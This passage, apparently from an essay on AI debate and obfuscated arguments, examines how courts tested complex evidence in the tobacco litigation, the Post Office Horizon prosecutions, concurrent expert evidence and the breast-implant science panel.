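In 1996 Liggett's parent settled several lawsuits and promised to help the plaintiffs against the other tobacco companies, according to *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy*. Liggett waived privilege over about 2,000 documents, which the special master examined first. The other companies fought the release of the 39,000 documents until April 1998, when the US Supreme Court refused to block it. The trial was almost over by then, and the parties settled a month later, before the jury could decide whether there had been a fraud.

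### What the documents proved

The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress wrote with organised crime in mind. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury for about nine months. In her 2006 ruling, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, she found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. Her findings and order run to 1,683 pages, according to Sebok (2006), *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry*.

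Three documents that Minnesota's lawyers had already used show how evidence of this kind works, and how much each piece can prove:

- In 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research and wrote that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. This shows that the company had the evidence before it signed the Frank Statement, though not that its executives were convinced. Teague later recalled that the company's top lawyer had advised it to collect the copies and destroy them.
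- In 1958 three British scientists visited American companies and reported that everyone they met, with one exception, believed smoking caused lung cancer. This shows that the belief was widespread in the industry, although it is a second-hand account.
- In 1972 an official at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described its strategy over nearly 20 years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". This shows what the public statements were for.

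In Minnesota, the companies complained that the state's lawyers had picked out incriminating documents and ignored the rest. The same objection worked for Cioffi and Tannin, whose fuller correspondence changed the meaning of an email. But the tobacco companies knew their own files best, and the special master found that they had not disputed what the documents said or offered others to show that the selection was misleading.

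Some documents proved less than they first seemed to. An R.J. Reynolds memo proposed removing or "invalidating" research reports to protect the company in lawsuits. But on the day the memo came up at the Minnesota trial, no evidence showed that anyone had removed a report, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers, researchers consulted*.

Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrective statements and stop using terms such as "light" and "low tar". She also ordered them to keep their litigation documents public for another 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009.

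The settlements have made about 70 million pages public, and researchers have used them to study much more than lung cancer. In 1998 Richard Hurt and Channing Robertson, who had both testified for Minnesota, published an early analysis of the documents on nicotine. It described how the companies privately accepted that nicotine was addictive and studied how to design cigarettes that delivered it more effectively. In one example from the Minnesota evidence, R.J. Reynolds examined Marlboro cigarettes in 1973 to learn why they were selling so well. It concluded that Philip Morris had made the smoke less acidic, which gave smokers a faster dose of nicotine. The archive contains only what the companies wrote down, kept and handed over.

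### Belief and truth

In the early cases, a plaintiff had to answer every reason the companies gave for doubting that smoking caused cancer. The later cases needed a much shorter argument:

1. The companies told the public that the link was unproven.
2. They did not believe this themselves.
3. They therefore deceived the public.

A reader can follow this without deciding whether a particular mouse experiment was sound. It resembles the comparison of Skilling's two statements about broadband, and it leaves the long argument about causation unexamined.

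A claim can be true even if the person making it doesn't believe it. If a company had cynically paid scientists to question the link between smoking and cancer, and the link had turned out to be a coincidence, the company's denials would have been dishonest but correct. The internal documents also add less to the case for causation than one might expect. Teague was summarising other people's published studies, so his conclusion was not separate evidence that smoking causes cancer.

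That evidence had to come from outside the companies. By 1953 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had compared the smoking habits of hospital patients with and without lung cancer, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham had produced tumours in mice with cigarette tar. Later studies followed large groups of smokers and non-smokers for years. These methods have different weaknesses. Patients who misremembered how much they smoked could distort a hospital survey, but not an experiment on mice. The case for causation is therefore stable in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' sense, because an error in any one study would not overturn it. The documents then showed why the companies had kept denying that smoking causes cancer.

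The tobacco defence meets the first condition for an obfuscated argument, since independent evidence shows that its conclusion was false, but it fails the third. In 1979 a consultant to British American Tobacco, Brown & Williamson's parent, easily found the flaws in one of the Tobacco Institute's publications. He said that it chose its evidence very selectively and that its writers did not seem to understand causation. The companies won by attrition and concealment, before juries that had to find for the defence if the question remained open.

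Proving insincerity can defeat another long argument only if the liar wrote down the truth, a court can force the release of those records, and somebody can pay for the search. The tobacco companies tried to avoid creating such records. In the 1960s, R.J. Reynolds told one researcher to leave his work on a group of carcinogens in his laboratory notebook and not write a final report. In 1970 it abruptly closed a laboratory where mice exposed to smoke had developed emphysema, and dismissed 26 scientists. The special master found evidence that the companies had agreed not to do such research themselves, and the companies had not rebutted it.

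William Dunn, a scientist at Philip Morris, summarised the legal reasoning behind this in 1980: "We within the industry are ignorant of any relationship between smoking and disease." This was untrue, because the tobacco companies had already learned too much. But a company that avoided the research from the start could say it truthfully, and no search of its files would find a document that contradicted it. Reading an AI debater's private reasoning has the same limit. If the debater never worked out whether its answer was true, its reasoning will contain no admission that the answer is false, and the judge will need another way to check.

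## The Post Office Horizon cases

In the Post Office cases, the accuser had the complicated evidence, whereas the tobacco companies had used a mass of disputed research to defend themselves. From 2000 the Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches because an accounting system called Horizon showed shortfalls in their accounts. Many of them were sure the total was wrong but couldn't say which entry had caused the error, and Post Office staff often couldn't either. This may be the closest any court has come to an obfuscated argument. But Fujitsu, which supplied and maintained Horizon, kept detailed records of the system's faults, and the courts that convicted these people rarely saw them.

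### How a software fault became a debt

Subpostmasters run most British post offices under contract, often alongside a shop. Horizon, which the Post Office introduced from 1999, recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash at a branch and calculated how much money should be there. The subpostmaster regularly counted the cash and stock. If the count came to less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

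Suppose a branch starts the month with £20,000, receives a delivery of £8,000, takes in £50,000 from customers and pays out £60,000. It should have £18,000 left. If Horizon records the delivery twice, its figure is £26,000 and the branch seems to have lost £8,000, although nobody has taken anything. To find the mistake, the subpostmaster might have to check thousands of entries against paper receipts. That would not help if the fault lay in a part of the system they couldn't see.

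The Post Office generally expected subpostmasters to cover shortfalls themselves. Subpostmasters had to accept Horizon's figures to begin the next accounting period, and some entered false cash totals to keep their branches open. They could then be charged with false accounting even if no money had ever been missing.

British courts convicted about 1,000 people over the period, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that some 236 went to prison and that only 50 to 60 of those prosecuted escaped conviction. English law lets organisations prosecute privately, and the Post Office brought most of the cases itself, which made it the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

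### Why an error nobody could find counted against the defendant

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 instead required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the machine had been operating properly and that nobody had misused it in a way that made the record inaccurate. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission. The Post Office had argued for the change when the commission consulted on it. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports the barrister Paul Marshall's criticism that the commission's advice wrongly assumed that operators cause most computer errors and can see most of them.

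A defendant could rebut the presumption, but doing so was circular:

1. Horizon showed a shortfall, and the court presumed that Horizon was right.
2. The subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault.
3. Fujitsu had the records that might contain this evidence.
4. To get those records, the subpostmaster had to explain what to look for, which was hard to do without having seen them.

The civil courts reached a similar result in a different way. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, repeatedly called the Post Office's helpline about shortfalls that grew to about £26,000. The Post Office sued him, and he represented himself. In 2007 the judge held that Castleton had to prove his signed accounts were wrong. He couldn't, and the judge concluded that Horizon must have been working properly. The court ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, and he went bankrupt.

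Even a very reliable system can often be wrong about disputed shortfalls. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce 12 accounts a year, and Horizon creates a large false shortfall in one account out of every 2,000, or 60 a year. If subpostmasters steal money in another 60 accounts, Horizon is right 99.95% of the time, but half of the large shortfalls are false. A court that presumes each shortfall is real because Horizon is usually right will convict as many innocent people as guilty ones.

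A subpostmaster who told a jury that one of a branch's 10,000 entries was probably wrong gave an opinion but no evidence. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator may make this kind of claim.

### The trial of Seema Misra

Seema Misra took over the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005. The Post Office suspended her in 2008 and accused her of stealing £74,000, as The Independent reports. She admitted false accounting but denied theft, and went on trial at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010.

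Unlike most defendants, Misra had a computer expert, Professor Charles McLachlan. He asked for a lot of information about Horizon and connected systems. The Post Office and Fujitsu gave him a substantial amount, much of it about a single fault, the Callendar Square bug. But according to the *Briefing Note on Trial Transcripts in R v Seema Misra*, a confidential document that the public inquiry later published, the material seems to have reached him piecemeal. He also had no chance to examine how the Post Office recorded deliveries of cash, reconciled its accounts or corrected branch entries outside Horizon. An error in any of these could have produced a false shortfall.

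McLachlan got much of his information from Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who was also the prosecution's expert and whose job was to refute him. On 3 March, Jenkins told the prosecution in his email *Regina v Seema Misra Guildford Crown Court Trial* (2010) that he had "now got hold of" transaction logs starting in December 2006. The trial was due to begin in 12 days, and McLachlan was already on his fifth report. Two days earlier, in a message of the same title (2010), the Post Office lawyer Jarnail Singh had asked Jenkins to speak to McLachlan about his concerns and to "deal with it and rebut it".

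Warwick Tatford, who prosecuted Misra, has since apologised for his part in an unfair trial. He told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) that he couldn't see how McLachlan could have worked without considerable help from Fujitsu, and that perhaps the prosecution should also have had an independent expert. Tatford said in his written statement to the inquiry that he had made it very clear to Jenkins that he must be frank with McLachlan about problems in Horizon. Jenkins told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert's duties to him.

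At the trial, Jenkins accepted that the Callendar Square bug had existed but said he had found no sign of it at West Byfleet. He did not tell the jury about another fault, the receipts and payments mismatch bug. He had written a note about it on 29 September, which Post Office lawyers received on 8 October, three days before the trial began. Staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office had also discussed the bug at a meeting. Their record of the meeting includes a warning that news of the bug could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies".

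This bug did not cause Misra's shortfall, because it affected Horizon Online, a version the Post Office introduced in 2010, two years after suspending her. But the prosecution had argued that she would have noticed a fault in the system. The mismatch bug made a branch's accounts appear to balance when the central records showed a difference, so it proved that a subpostmaster could be unaware of a serious error. McLachlan could have used it to answer this argument without finding anything wrong in Misra's own accounts.

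The jury convicted Misra of theft. She was eight weeks pregnant when the judge sent her to prison for 15 months. The day after the verdict, a Post Office email about the case, Benjamin's *Regina v Seema Misra* (2010), criticised the number of disclosure requests and described the defence as an "unprecedented attack on the Horizon system". It also expressed hope that the conviction would discourage other defendants from blaming Horizon. As a repeat player, the Post Office had more at stake than £74,000, because a successful attack on Horizon could have undermined its other prosecutions.

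### How Bates v Post Office changed the question

Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster who had lost his branch in a dispute over shortfalls, led a group of 555 claimants against the Post Office. The High Court approved the group action in 2017. Mr Justice Fraser began with the questions that many claims had in common rather than with individual branches.

The first trial dealt with the "common issues", which were mostly about the contract. In March 2019 Fraser ruled that the Post Office owed subpostmasters a duty of good faith. He also ruled that, under the main version of the contract, the Post Office could demand money for a shortfall in Horizon only if it proved that the subpostmaster's carelessness or error had caused a real loss.

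The second trial dealt with 15 "Horizon issues", such as whether bugs could cause false shortfalls and whether Fujitsu could change a branch's accounts remotely. The court could answer these questions without tracing the missing money at all 555 branches. Each claimant still had to prove a personal loss later, but by then knew what the system could do.

The most important records were Fujitsu's tickets for individual incidents and its Known Error Log, in which support staff described faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office's lawyers questioned whether the log existed, then argued that it was irrelevant and that Fujitsu, not the Post Office, controlled it. Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert, eventually got access to thousands of log entries and more than 200,000 incident tickets. The Post Office disclosed thousands of further log entries after the trial ended.

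Coyne was able to work through the volume of material because support staff had written it to help colleagues find and fix problems. Entries described symptoms, and tickets often named the branch. By trial, he and the Post Office's own expert, Robert Worden, agreed there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 separate bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts.

In his 16 December judgment in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), Fraser found that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls. He said the original version of Horizon was not "remotely robust". Horizon Online was better, but until 2017 it still didn't justify the Post Office's confidence in it.

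Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff could insert or change data in branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had publicly denied this for years. Richard Roll, who worked in Fujitsu's support team from 2001 to 2004, testified that his colleagues had done it, and Fujitsu witnesses who first disputed his account later accepted much of it. In the original system, a remote change could look as though someone at the branch had made it. Fujitsu had also kept poor records of what users with the highest access privileges did, so a subpostmaster couldn't rule out a remote change even with every surviving log.

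Days after losing the first trial, the Post Office asked Fraser to step down for apparent bias. He refused, and so did the Court of Appeal. The Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop the subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that Bates has accused the Post Office of trying to run the claimants out of money.

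That strategy of attrition partly worked. The Post Office settled for about £58 million a few days before the second judgment. Lawyers and the company that funded the claim took about £46 million, leaving each claimant with a little over £20,000 on average. Although they had won the case, claimants who had lost homes and businesses recovered only a fraction of their losses. The government later set up separate compensation schemes.

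### Whether anybody knew where the errors were

Fraser lists each fault with the years in which branches experienced it in an appendix to the judgment, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019). Five of them show how much the answer varied:

| Fault | Years | What went wrong | Who knew the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callendar Square | 2000–2006 | Counters in a branch stopped sharing data, so a transaction could be missing or recorded twice | Fujitsu staff knew of the problem for years before they fixed it |
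| Phantom transactions | 2001 | Transactions appeared that branch staff said they had not made | Nobody established a cause, and Fujitsu blamed users |
| Receipts and payments mismatch | 2010 | About 60 branches appeared to balance when central records showed a difference | Fujitsu and Post Office staff knew within months |
| Suspense account | 2010–2013 | Old entries reappeared in the accounts of 14 branches | Fujitsu found the cause only after the error had recurred |
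| Dalmellington | 2010–2015 | Horizon could record one delivery of cash several times | Fujitsu diagnosed it after five years, when a branch reported a £24,000 discrepancy |

The Callendar Square bug is the clearest example of concealment. In 2006 a Fujitsu support specialist wrote that the problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". A subpostmaster whose branch had this bug was looking for an error that Fujitsu already understood. The mismatch bug is similar because the people who discussed it decided how much to tell the branches.

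Fujitsu later counted 112 occurrences of the Dalmellington bug at 88 branches, but until 2015 it didn't know that they had a common cause. The Post Office corrected most of the false entries anyway, because its cash depots had their own records of what they had sent. With an independent record, it could find a wrong total without knowing what had caused it. The branches had no such protection against faults in transactions that only Horizon recorded.

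The phantom transactions come closest to an obfuscated argument. Engineers who visited one branch reported seeing the problem. Fujitsu still attributed such incidents to user error and closed the matter, because nobody had proved another explanation. A subpostmaster prosecuted over one of these transactions could have had every document Fujitsu held and still not have known what had happened.

Post Office staff were often in the same position. A Post Office investigator examined the case of Jo Hamilton, a subpostmistress in Hampshire with a shortfall of about £36,000, and reported that he could find no evidence of theft. The Post Office charged her with theft anyway, then dropped that charge when she admitted false accounting. In 2013 Helen Rose, a Post Office fraud analyst, examined a transaction that the system had reversed automatically, although the records suggested that a subpostmaster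 had reversed it. Rose worried that even the detailed logs did not make such corrections clear.

These examples suggest that the two readings apply to different claims. The prosecution usually made a long, mostly hidden argument that a branch should have had a particular sum of money. Often neither side could say which entry was false, and finding out might have cost far more than the shortfall. For that claim, the third of the four conditions was sometimes met. Nobody identified the error behind Misra's £74,000 shortfall, even when a court overturned her conviction 11 years later.

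But to convict, the jury also had to believe that Horizon was unlikely to create a false shortfall without the user noticing. Fujitsu's error logs showed that this was wrong, and a lawyer could have explained why in a few minutes. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that Jenkins had known about bugs and failed to tell the courts. The Post Office did not tell Misra. If her jury had known about the bugs, it could have had a reasonable doubt about the total without locating the error in it.

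Concealment is therefore the better explanation for the convictions as a whole, but it worked so well because individual accounts were so hard to check. The Post Office and Fujitsu controlled both the complicated records and the error logs that showed their faults. In a simpler system, subpostmasters could have found the false entries themselves, and hiding the logs would have made less difference.

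Subpostmasters had one other source of evidence in each other's experiences. One person with an unexplained shortfall may be a thief, but it is harder to believe that of hundreds who have never met and describe similar problems. Many said the helpline had told them nobody else was having trouble. In 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and others began to realise they were not the only ones.

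### The appeals and the inquiry

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Misra, Hamilton and 37 others. It ruled that they could not have had fair trials, and that prosecuting them had been "an affront to the conscience of the court". The judges said that the Post Office had treated a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a definite loss, and had in effect left defendants to prove that no loss had occurred. Without disclosure, the defendants could not do this.

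The court rejected three other appeals because those prosecutions hadn't depended on Horizon. They had separate evidence of guilt that a software fault could not explain. This test was workable for old convictions because judges could apply it without reconstructing anyone's accounts.

But appeals were slow, and many victims distrusted the courts too much to bring one. Parliament therefore passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed convictions that met set criteria without examining each case. The Act had quashed 611 convictions by early 2026, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). Ministers accepted that it might also clear some people who had stolen money. The mass exoneration is good evidence that many of the accusations were false, but it can't show what happened at any one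 branch.

A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The volume dealt mainly with compensation and the effect on victims. Williams found a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides. He also concluded that Fujitsu employees had known of the bugs, that senior people at the Post Office knew or should have known, and that both organisations had maintained a fiction that Horizon's data was always accurate. A further volume will cover how this happened and who was responsible. Headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* up to the end of November 2026 did not mention its publication.

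Police are still investigating possible crimes, including perjury. According to Computer Weekly, in May 2026 they had eight million documents and 111 investigators, and warned that they could miss their 2028 target for sending files to prosecutors by up to five years unless they got roughly twice as many staff.

### Reforming the presumption

The government asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice blamed the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and pointed out that no rule about computers could stop a party from misleading a court. It accepted that changing the presumption might help defendants challenge computer evidence, but worried that making prosecutors prove that every device had worked correctly would slow trials, many of which involve text messages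 or other routine digital records.

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69. She argued in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases, because a lone defendant can't look inside a company's system. She withdrew the proposal and returned in March with a more flexible one. It would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

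During the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot, who had long campaigned for the subpostmasters, said the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. According to Hansard, he also described a letter from the minister about other countries. France, for example, requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires a system to meet formal test protocols before a court relies on its output. Arbuthnot said criminal justice in such countries had not ground to a halt. Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too.

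The presumption appears to remain in force. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) record no discussion of computer evidence at its meeting on 12 June 2026. In September the government's web page still listed its call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), as closed, without an outcome.

Restoring section 69 might not have prevented Misra's conviction. Courts had applied it loosely, and in 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working properly. In 2010 the prosecution could have called Jenkins to say the same about Horizon. A duty to hand over the error log would have helped her more, because McLachlan could then have tested what Jenkins said. But changing the burden of proof would matter most for faults like the phantom transactions, which nobody could explain from the logs.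 If the prosecution has to show that a total is reliable, an error that nobody can find no longer counts against the defendant.

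## Court procedures for breaking up and testing complex evidence

By the second *Bates* trial, the opposing computer experts agreed that Horizon had bugs, so the judge could focus on what they still disputed. Courts have several procedures for narrowing technical disputes, some of which rely on the parties' own experts and others on a neutral specialist. These procedures can make a long argument much easier to judge, but most of them work only if someone can identify where the argument might be wrong.

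### Putting opposing experts together

In a traditional trial, one side presents all its evidence, including its expert, before the other side begins. In Australia, this could leave weeks or months between the two experts' testimony, and judges also suspected experts of arguing for whoever had hired them. The country's Competition Tribunal began hearing opposing experts together, and the Supreme Court of New South Wales later adopted the practice. Its formal name is concurrent expert evidence, but lawyers usually call it hot-tubbing.

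Genn (2012), in *Manchester Concurrent Evidence Pilot*, describes the usual steps:

1. Each expert writes a report, and the two sides exchange them.
2. The experts meet without the parties or their lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on and what they dispute.
3. The parties turn the disputes into a numbered agenda for the judge.
4. At the trial, the experts take the oath together and sit together. The judge goes through the agenda, asking for each expert's view and encouraging them to question each other.
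5. The lawyers may ask questions too, and the judge finally checks that the experts have been able to explain themselves fully.

Suppose two engineers disagree about the result of a 300-step calculation. If they meet and find that they differ on only four steps, the judge can hear both of them on each of the four and skip the other 296. This works well against overload. But an engineer who is sure the result is wrong and can't fault any particular step has almost nothing to put on the agenda. English rules require the experts' joint statement to give reasons for each disagreement, and a general doubt is hard to justify in that form.

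Hot-tubbing also does little to prevent concealment. An expert who knows about a damaging test can leave it out of the joint statement. Judges are also very unlikely to use the procedure on any issue where one side seriously challenges an expert's honesty or competence.

Sir Rupert Jackson, a judge who reviewed the cost of English civil cases in 2009, recommended trying the Australian method. Courts in Manchester began a pilot in June 2010, and the national rules included hot-tubbing from April 2013. England had less to fix than Australia because its courts already made experts meet and write joint statements, and usually heard opposing experts one right after the other. One English judge called the joint statement "often one of the most valuable documents in the case". Some of the benefit that people credit to hot-tubbing may therefore come from the experts' earlier meeting.

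### What the English evaluations measured

Genn's report on the Manchester pilot covers only three trials. They concerned whether vehicles were fit for their purpose, whether a substance had damaged a cargo, and where a boundary lay, which the two sides placed about 10 centimetres apart. Judges, lawyers and experts returned 16 questionnaires. All three judges liked the procedure, and the judge in the boundary case thought it had roughly halved the court time. One person estimated that it saved £7,000 to £10,000, while others saw no saving because experts charge for the whole day anyway. Parties in about 15 other cases had agreed to use the procedure, but most of those cases settled before trial. Genn said there was too little data for solid conclusions.

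The Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body, later published a larger review, *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016). It received survey responses from 14 judges, 33 lawyers and 51 expert witnesses. The table shows the share of each group who thought hot-tubbing had each benefit.

| Benefit | Judges | Lawyers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
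| Saved time at the trial | 100% | 56% | 73% |
| Improved the quality of the evidence | 83% | 84% | 60% |
| Helped the court decide disputed issues | 100% | 94% | 71% |
| Saved the parties money | 33% | 28% | 45% |

The judges' percentages are based on very few responses. Among totals up to 14, only six or twelve responses can produce 83%. The council sent the survey to about 50 judges, and those who replied may have been the most interested in the procedure.

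Both evaluations collected participants' opinions, but neither tested accuracy by comparing a court's findings with an answer known from another source. This matters because a judge can find two experts much easier to follow and still believe the wrong one.

The evidence on time is stronger because judges could compare the length of the hearing with the time they had planned for it. In a 2011 family case, expert evidence that might have filled two days took four hours. In a competition case between the mapping company Streetmap and Google, the economists' evidence took one day instead of the expected two. But the judge has to prepare thoroughly enough to lead the questioning, and that preparation can take longer than the trial time saved. The parties still have to pay for the reports, the meeting and the joint statement. Most respondents saw no overall saving for the parties, so hot-tubbing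 offers little protection against attrition.

### Confident experts and shared mistakes

A discussion among experts may favour whoever talks most forcefully. One expert told the Civil Justice Council that it was almost a case of "who dominates wins", and another worried about pairing an outspoken expert with a shy one. Whoever answers first can also shape the discussion. About 61% of the experts said the judge had not alternated who went first, but 75% of the lawyers said the judge had.

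The council replied mainly by drafting guidance that asks judges to put equivalent questions to each expert, alternate the order, and seat the experts so that they have equal standing. The older method also favours good performers, and it puts a lawyer who may not understand the subject between the expert and the judge. An expert in the Manchester pilot, who had been testifying for 43 years, said barristers often needed several attempts to grasp a technical point. In the hot tub, he could tell the judge immediately why he disagreed.

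Barristers in the pilot mostly thought the procedure less rigorous than cross-examination. They had a reason to dislike it because they had lost some control over the questioning, but the council took their concern seriously. An expert may sound certain only because the judge hasn't asked about a fact that would weaken the opinion. The council suggested that judges consider letting lawyers ask questions at the end of each topic. It also warned that experts may seem to agree when they do not. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New provisions for concurrent expert evidence or hot tubbing* (2017), the committee that writes the court rules later adopted a number of the council's recommendations.

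A mistake both experts make is harder to deal with, because a point they agree on never reaches the agenda. Suppose each expert has a 20% chance of overlooking a particular error. If they work independently, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If they learned the method from the same faulty textbook, both may miss it nearly 20% of the time. Cross-examination would probably not help, since barristers rely on their own expert to tell them what to ask. An expert with different training might notice the error, which is one reason for a court to bring in its own.

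### Masters, court-appointed experts and advisers

American federal judges can get outside help in three main roles. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure cover special masters, and the Federal Rules of Evidence cover court-appointed experts.

| Role | Authority | What the person does | How the parties can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special master | Civil Rule 53 | Manages part of a case, or hears evidence and recommends findings | Object to the findings, which the judge then normally considers afresh |
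| Court-appointed expert | Evidence Rule 706 | Reports findings and can testify as a witness | Question the expert before and during the trial |
| Technical adviser | The court's inherent power | Helps the judge understand the evidence, without testifying | Only as far as the judge allows |

A special master can do some of the judge's work, as one did in Minnesota's tobacco case by sampling the privileged documents. Under Rule 53, a master may hold trial proceedings without the parties' consent only on issues that no jury will decide, and only for an exceptional reason or a difficult calculation.

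A court-appointed expert cannot decide anything. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the judge choose anyone who agrees to serve, including someone neither party nominated. In most civil cases the parties share the cost as the judge directs. The judge may tell the jury that the court appointed the expert, and the rule does not stop the parties from calling their own experts.

A technical adviser is quicker and cheaper to use, but the parties may have no chance to challenge the advice, so a judge could decide a case on a mistaken argument that neither side has tested.

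### The breast implant panel

In the 1990s, thousands of women sued the makers of silicone gel breast implants, many claiming that silicone had caused diseases of the connective tissue and immune system. By October 1999, more than 27,000 federal cases had gone to Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama for pretrial proceedings. In *Neutral Science Panels*, Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001) describe how he tried to get a neutral answer to the scientific question the cases shared.

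One of the manufacturers suggested a national panel in 1994, but Pointer thought it would cost too much and that the science was changing too fast. Two years later, judges in New York and Oregon began to look for their own experts. The plaintiffs' national lawyers then asked Pointer for a single panel, partly because they feared the manufacturers would overwhelm local lawyers in one court after another.

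Pointer appointed four experts under Rule 706, one each in toxicology, immunology, epidemiology (disease in populations) and rheumatology (diseases of the joints and connective tissue). He asked them whether existing research gave a reliable basis for concluding that implants caused or worsened a list of conditions, and whether other specialists could reasonably disagree with their answers. If the supporting studies were too weak, the experts could say so without having to find the false step in anybody's argument.

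The parties sent the panel more than 2,000 documents. At Pointer's urging, each side then listed 40 priority articles for each expert, and the parties drew up a "top 100". Most of the experts found the lists very helpful, though one found them less useful because the parties had arranged them around their own arguments. The experts also searched the literature themselves and rarely found anything the parties had not sent at some point. The panel did reach a view, though the volume of paper slowed it down.

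The panel reported in November 1998:

- The toxicologist found that most of the animal evidence showed no effect of silicone implants on how often autoimmune disease occurred or how severe it was.
- The immunologist found many of the studies badly designed, and concluded that women with implants did not show a general abnormality of the immune system caused by silicone.
- The epidemiologist found no association between implants and connective tissue disease.
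- The rheumatologist found that many of the reported complaints were common in the general population, with no features distinctive to implants.

These findings resemble a stable argument, because a mistake in one chapter would not undo the others. However, the four disciplines overlapped, so the findings were less independent than they might seem. The rheumatologist relied mainly on epidemiological methods, and the toxicologist and immunologist both studied how the immune system responds to foreign substances.

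A plaintiffs' lawyer objected that Pointer had told the experts to use the standard of proof in their own fields. Scientists usually require more certainty than civil courts do, so a link that was 70% likely could have satisfied a civil court but not the panel. The epidemiologist found so little sign of any link that the choice of standard may not have mattered here, but it could decide a closer case.

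The process took more than three years, though most of the experts thought a year would have been enough with firmer deadlines. The panel cost about $940,000, mostly paid by the federal courts. The parties paid at least $1.16 million more for lawyers to represent the experts, who had never been through this kind of questioning. Editing the experts' videotaped testimony had added about $165,000 by the end of 2000. The total comes to about $2.26 million, or $84 for each of the 27,000 cases. An injured woman could not have bought such a review on her own for $84, so sharing one panel is a good defence against attrition when many cases depend on the same question, though a panel would rarely be worth the money for one lawsuit.

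In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones tried a cheaper version for about 70 cases. He appointed four technical advisers, who finished in about four months for a total of $76,000. Their separate reports were partly inconsistent. The reports gave Jones expert help, but he still made the decision himself. Although the epidemiologist among the advisers thought the reasoning of the plaintiffs' epidemiologists was generally sound, Jones excluded their testimony on other grounds.

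Cases before Pointer continued to settle at about the same rate, but claims about connective tissue and immune disease seem to have lost much of their value. Judges cited the panel's report, along with other studies, when they excluded testimony that implants caused these diseases. In one case a judge kept the panel's findings from the jury, which returned a verdict that contradicted them. He later overturned the $10 million award because it had no reliable scientific basis.

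Hooper and colleagues say that both panels' reports were consistent with later reviews by independent scientists. This agreement is better evidence of accuracy than the hot-tubbing surveys, although the later reviewers presumably relied on much of the same research. It also suggests that the claims about disease were not an obfuscated argument, since independent specialists could identify the weaknesses of the supporting studies at a small cost relative to the litigation as a whole.

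### Why judges rarely appoint experts

When the Federal Judicial Center began studying court-appointed experts in 1990, its researcher Joe Cecil found more articles calling for them than actual appointments, according to CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses*. To find out why, Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, surveyed federal judges by mail and interviewed some of them. Judges who made appointments usually recruited the experts themselves, often through personal or professional connections, and seldom chose the parties' nominees. In later work with Hooper, Cecil and Willging describe an appointment as an extraordinary step, suited to especially demanding evidence when the parties' own submissions are unlikely to allow a reasoned decision.

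The breast implant cases show some practical reasons for judges to hesitate. Pointer's selection panel spent about half its time checking candidates for conflicts of interest. Even so, one of the chosen experts later asked a manufacturer for money to support an unrelated medical conference. The plaintiffs tried to have the expert removed and the report withdrawn. Pointer refused, saying that his instructions had been ambiguous and that the expert's work was unbiased, but he let the plaintiffs' lawyers question the expert at length about the request for money. In Oregon, a medical school professor who was Jones's first cousin helped him find his advisers. Nobody complained, but a losing party might well have.

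Judges may also worry that the expert will in effect decide the case. Sidak (2013), in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, writes from his experience as a damages expert appointed by Judge Posner. He points out that jurors may be unable to tell which of two economists is more credible. A neutral third opinion could help them, but jurors who can't follow the economics may accept whatever the neutral economist says, including any mistakes.

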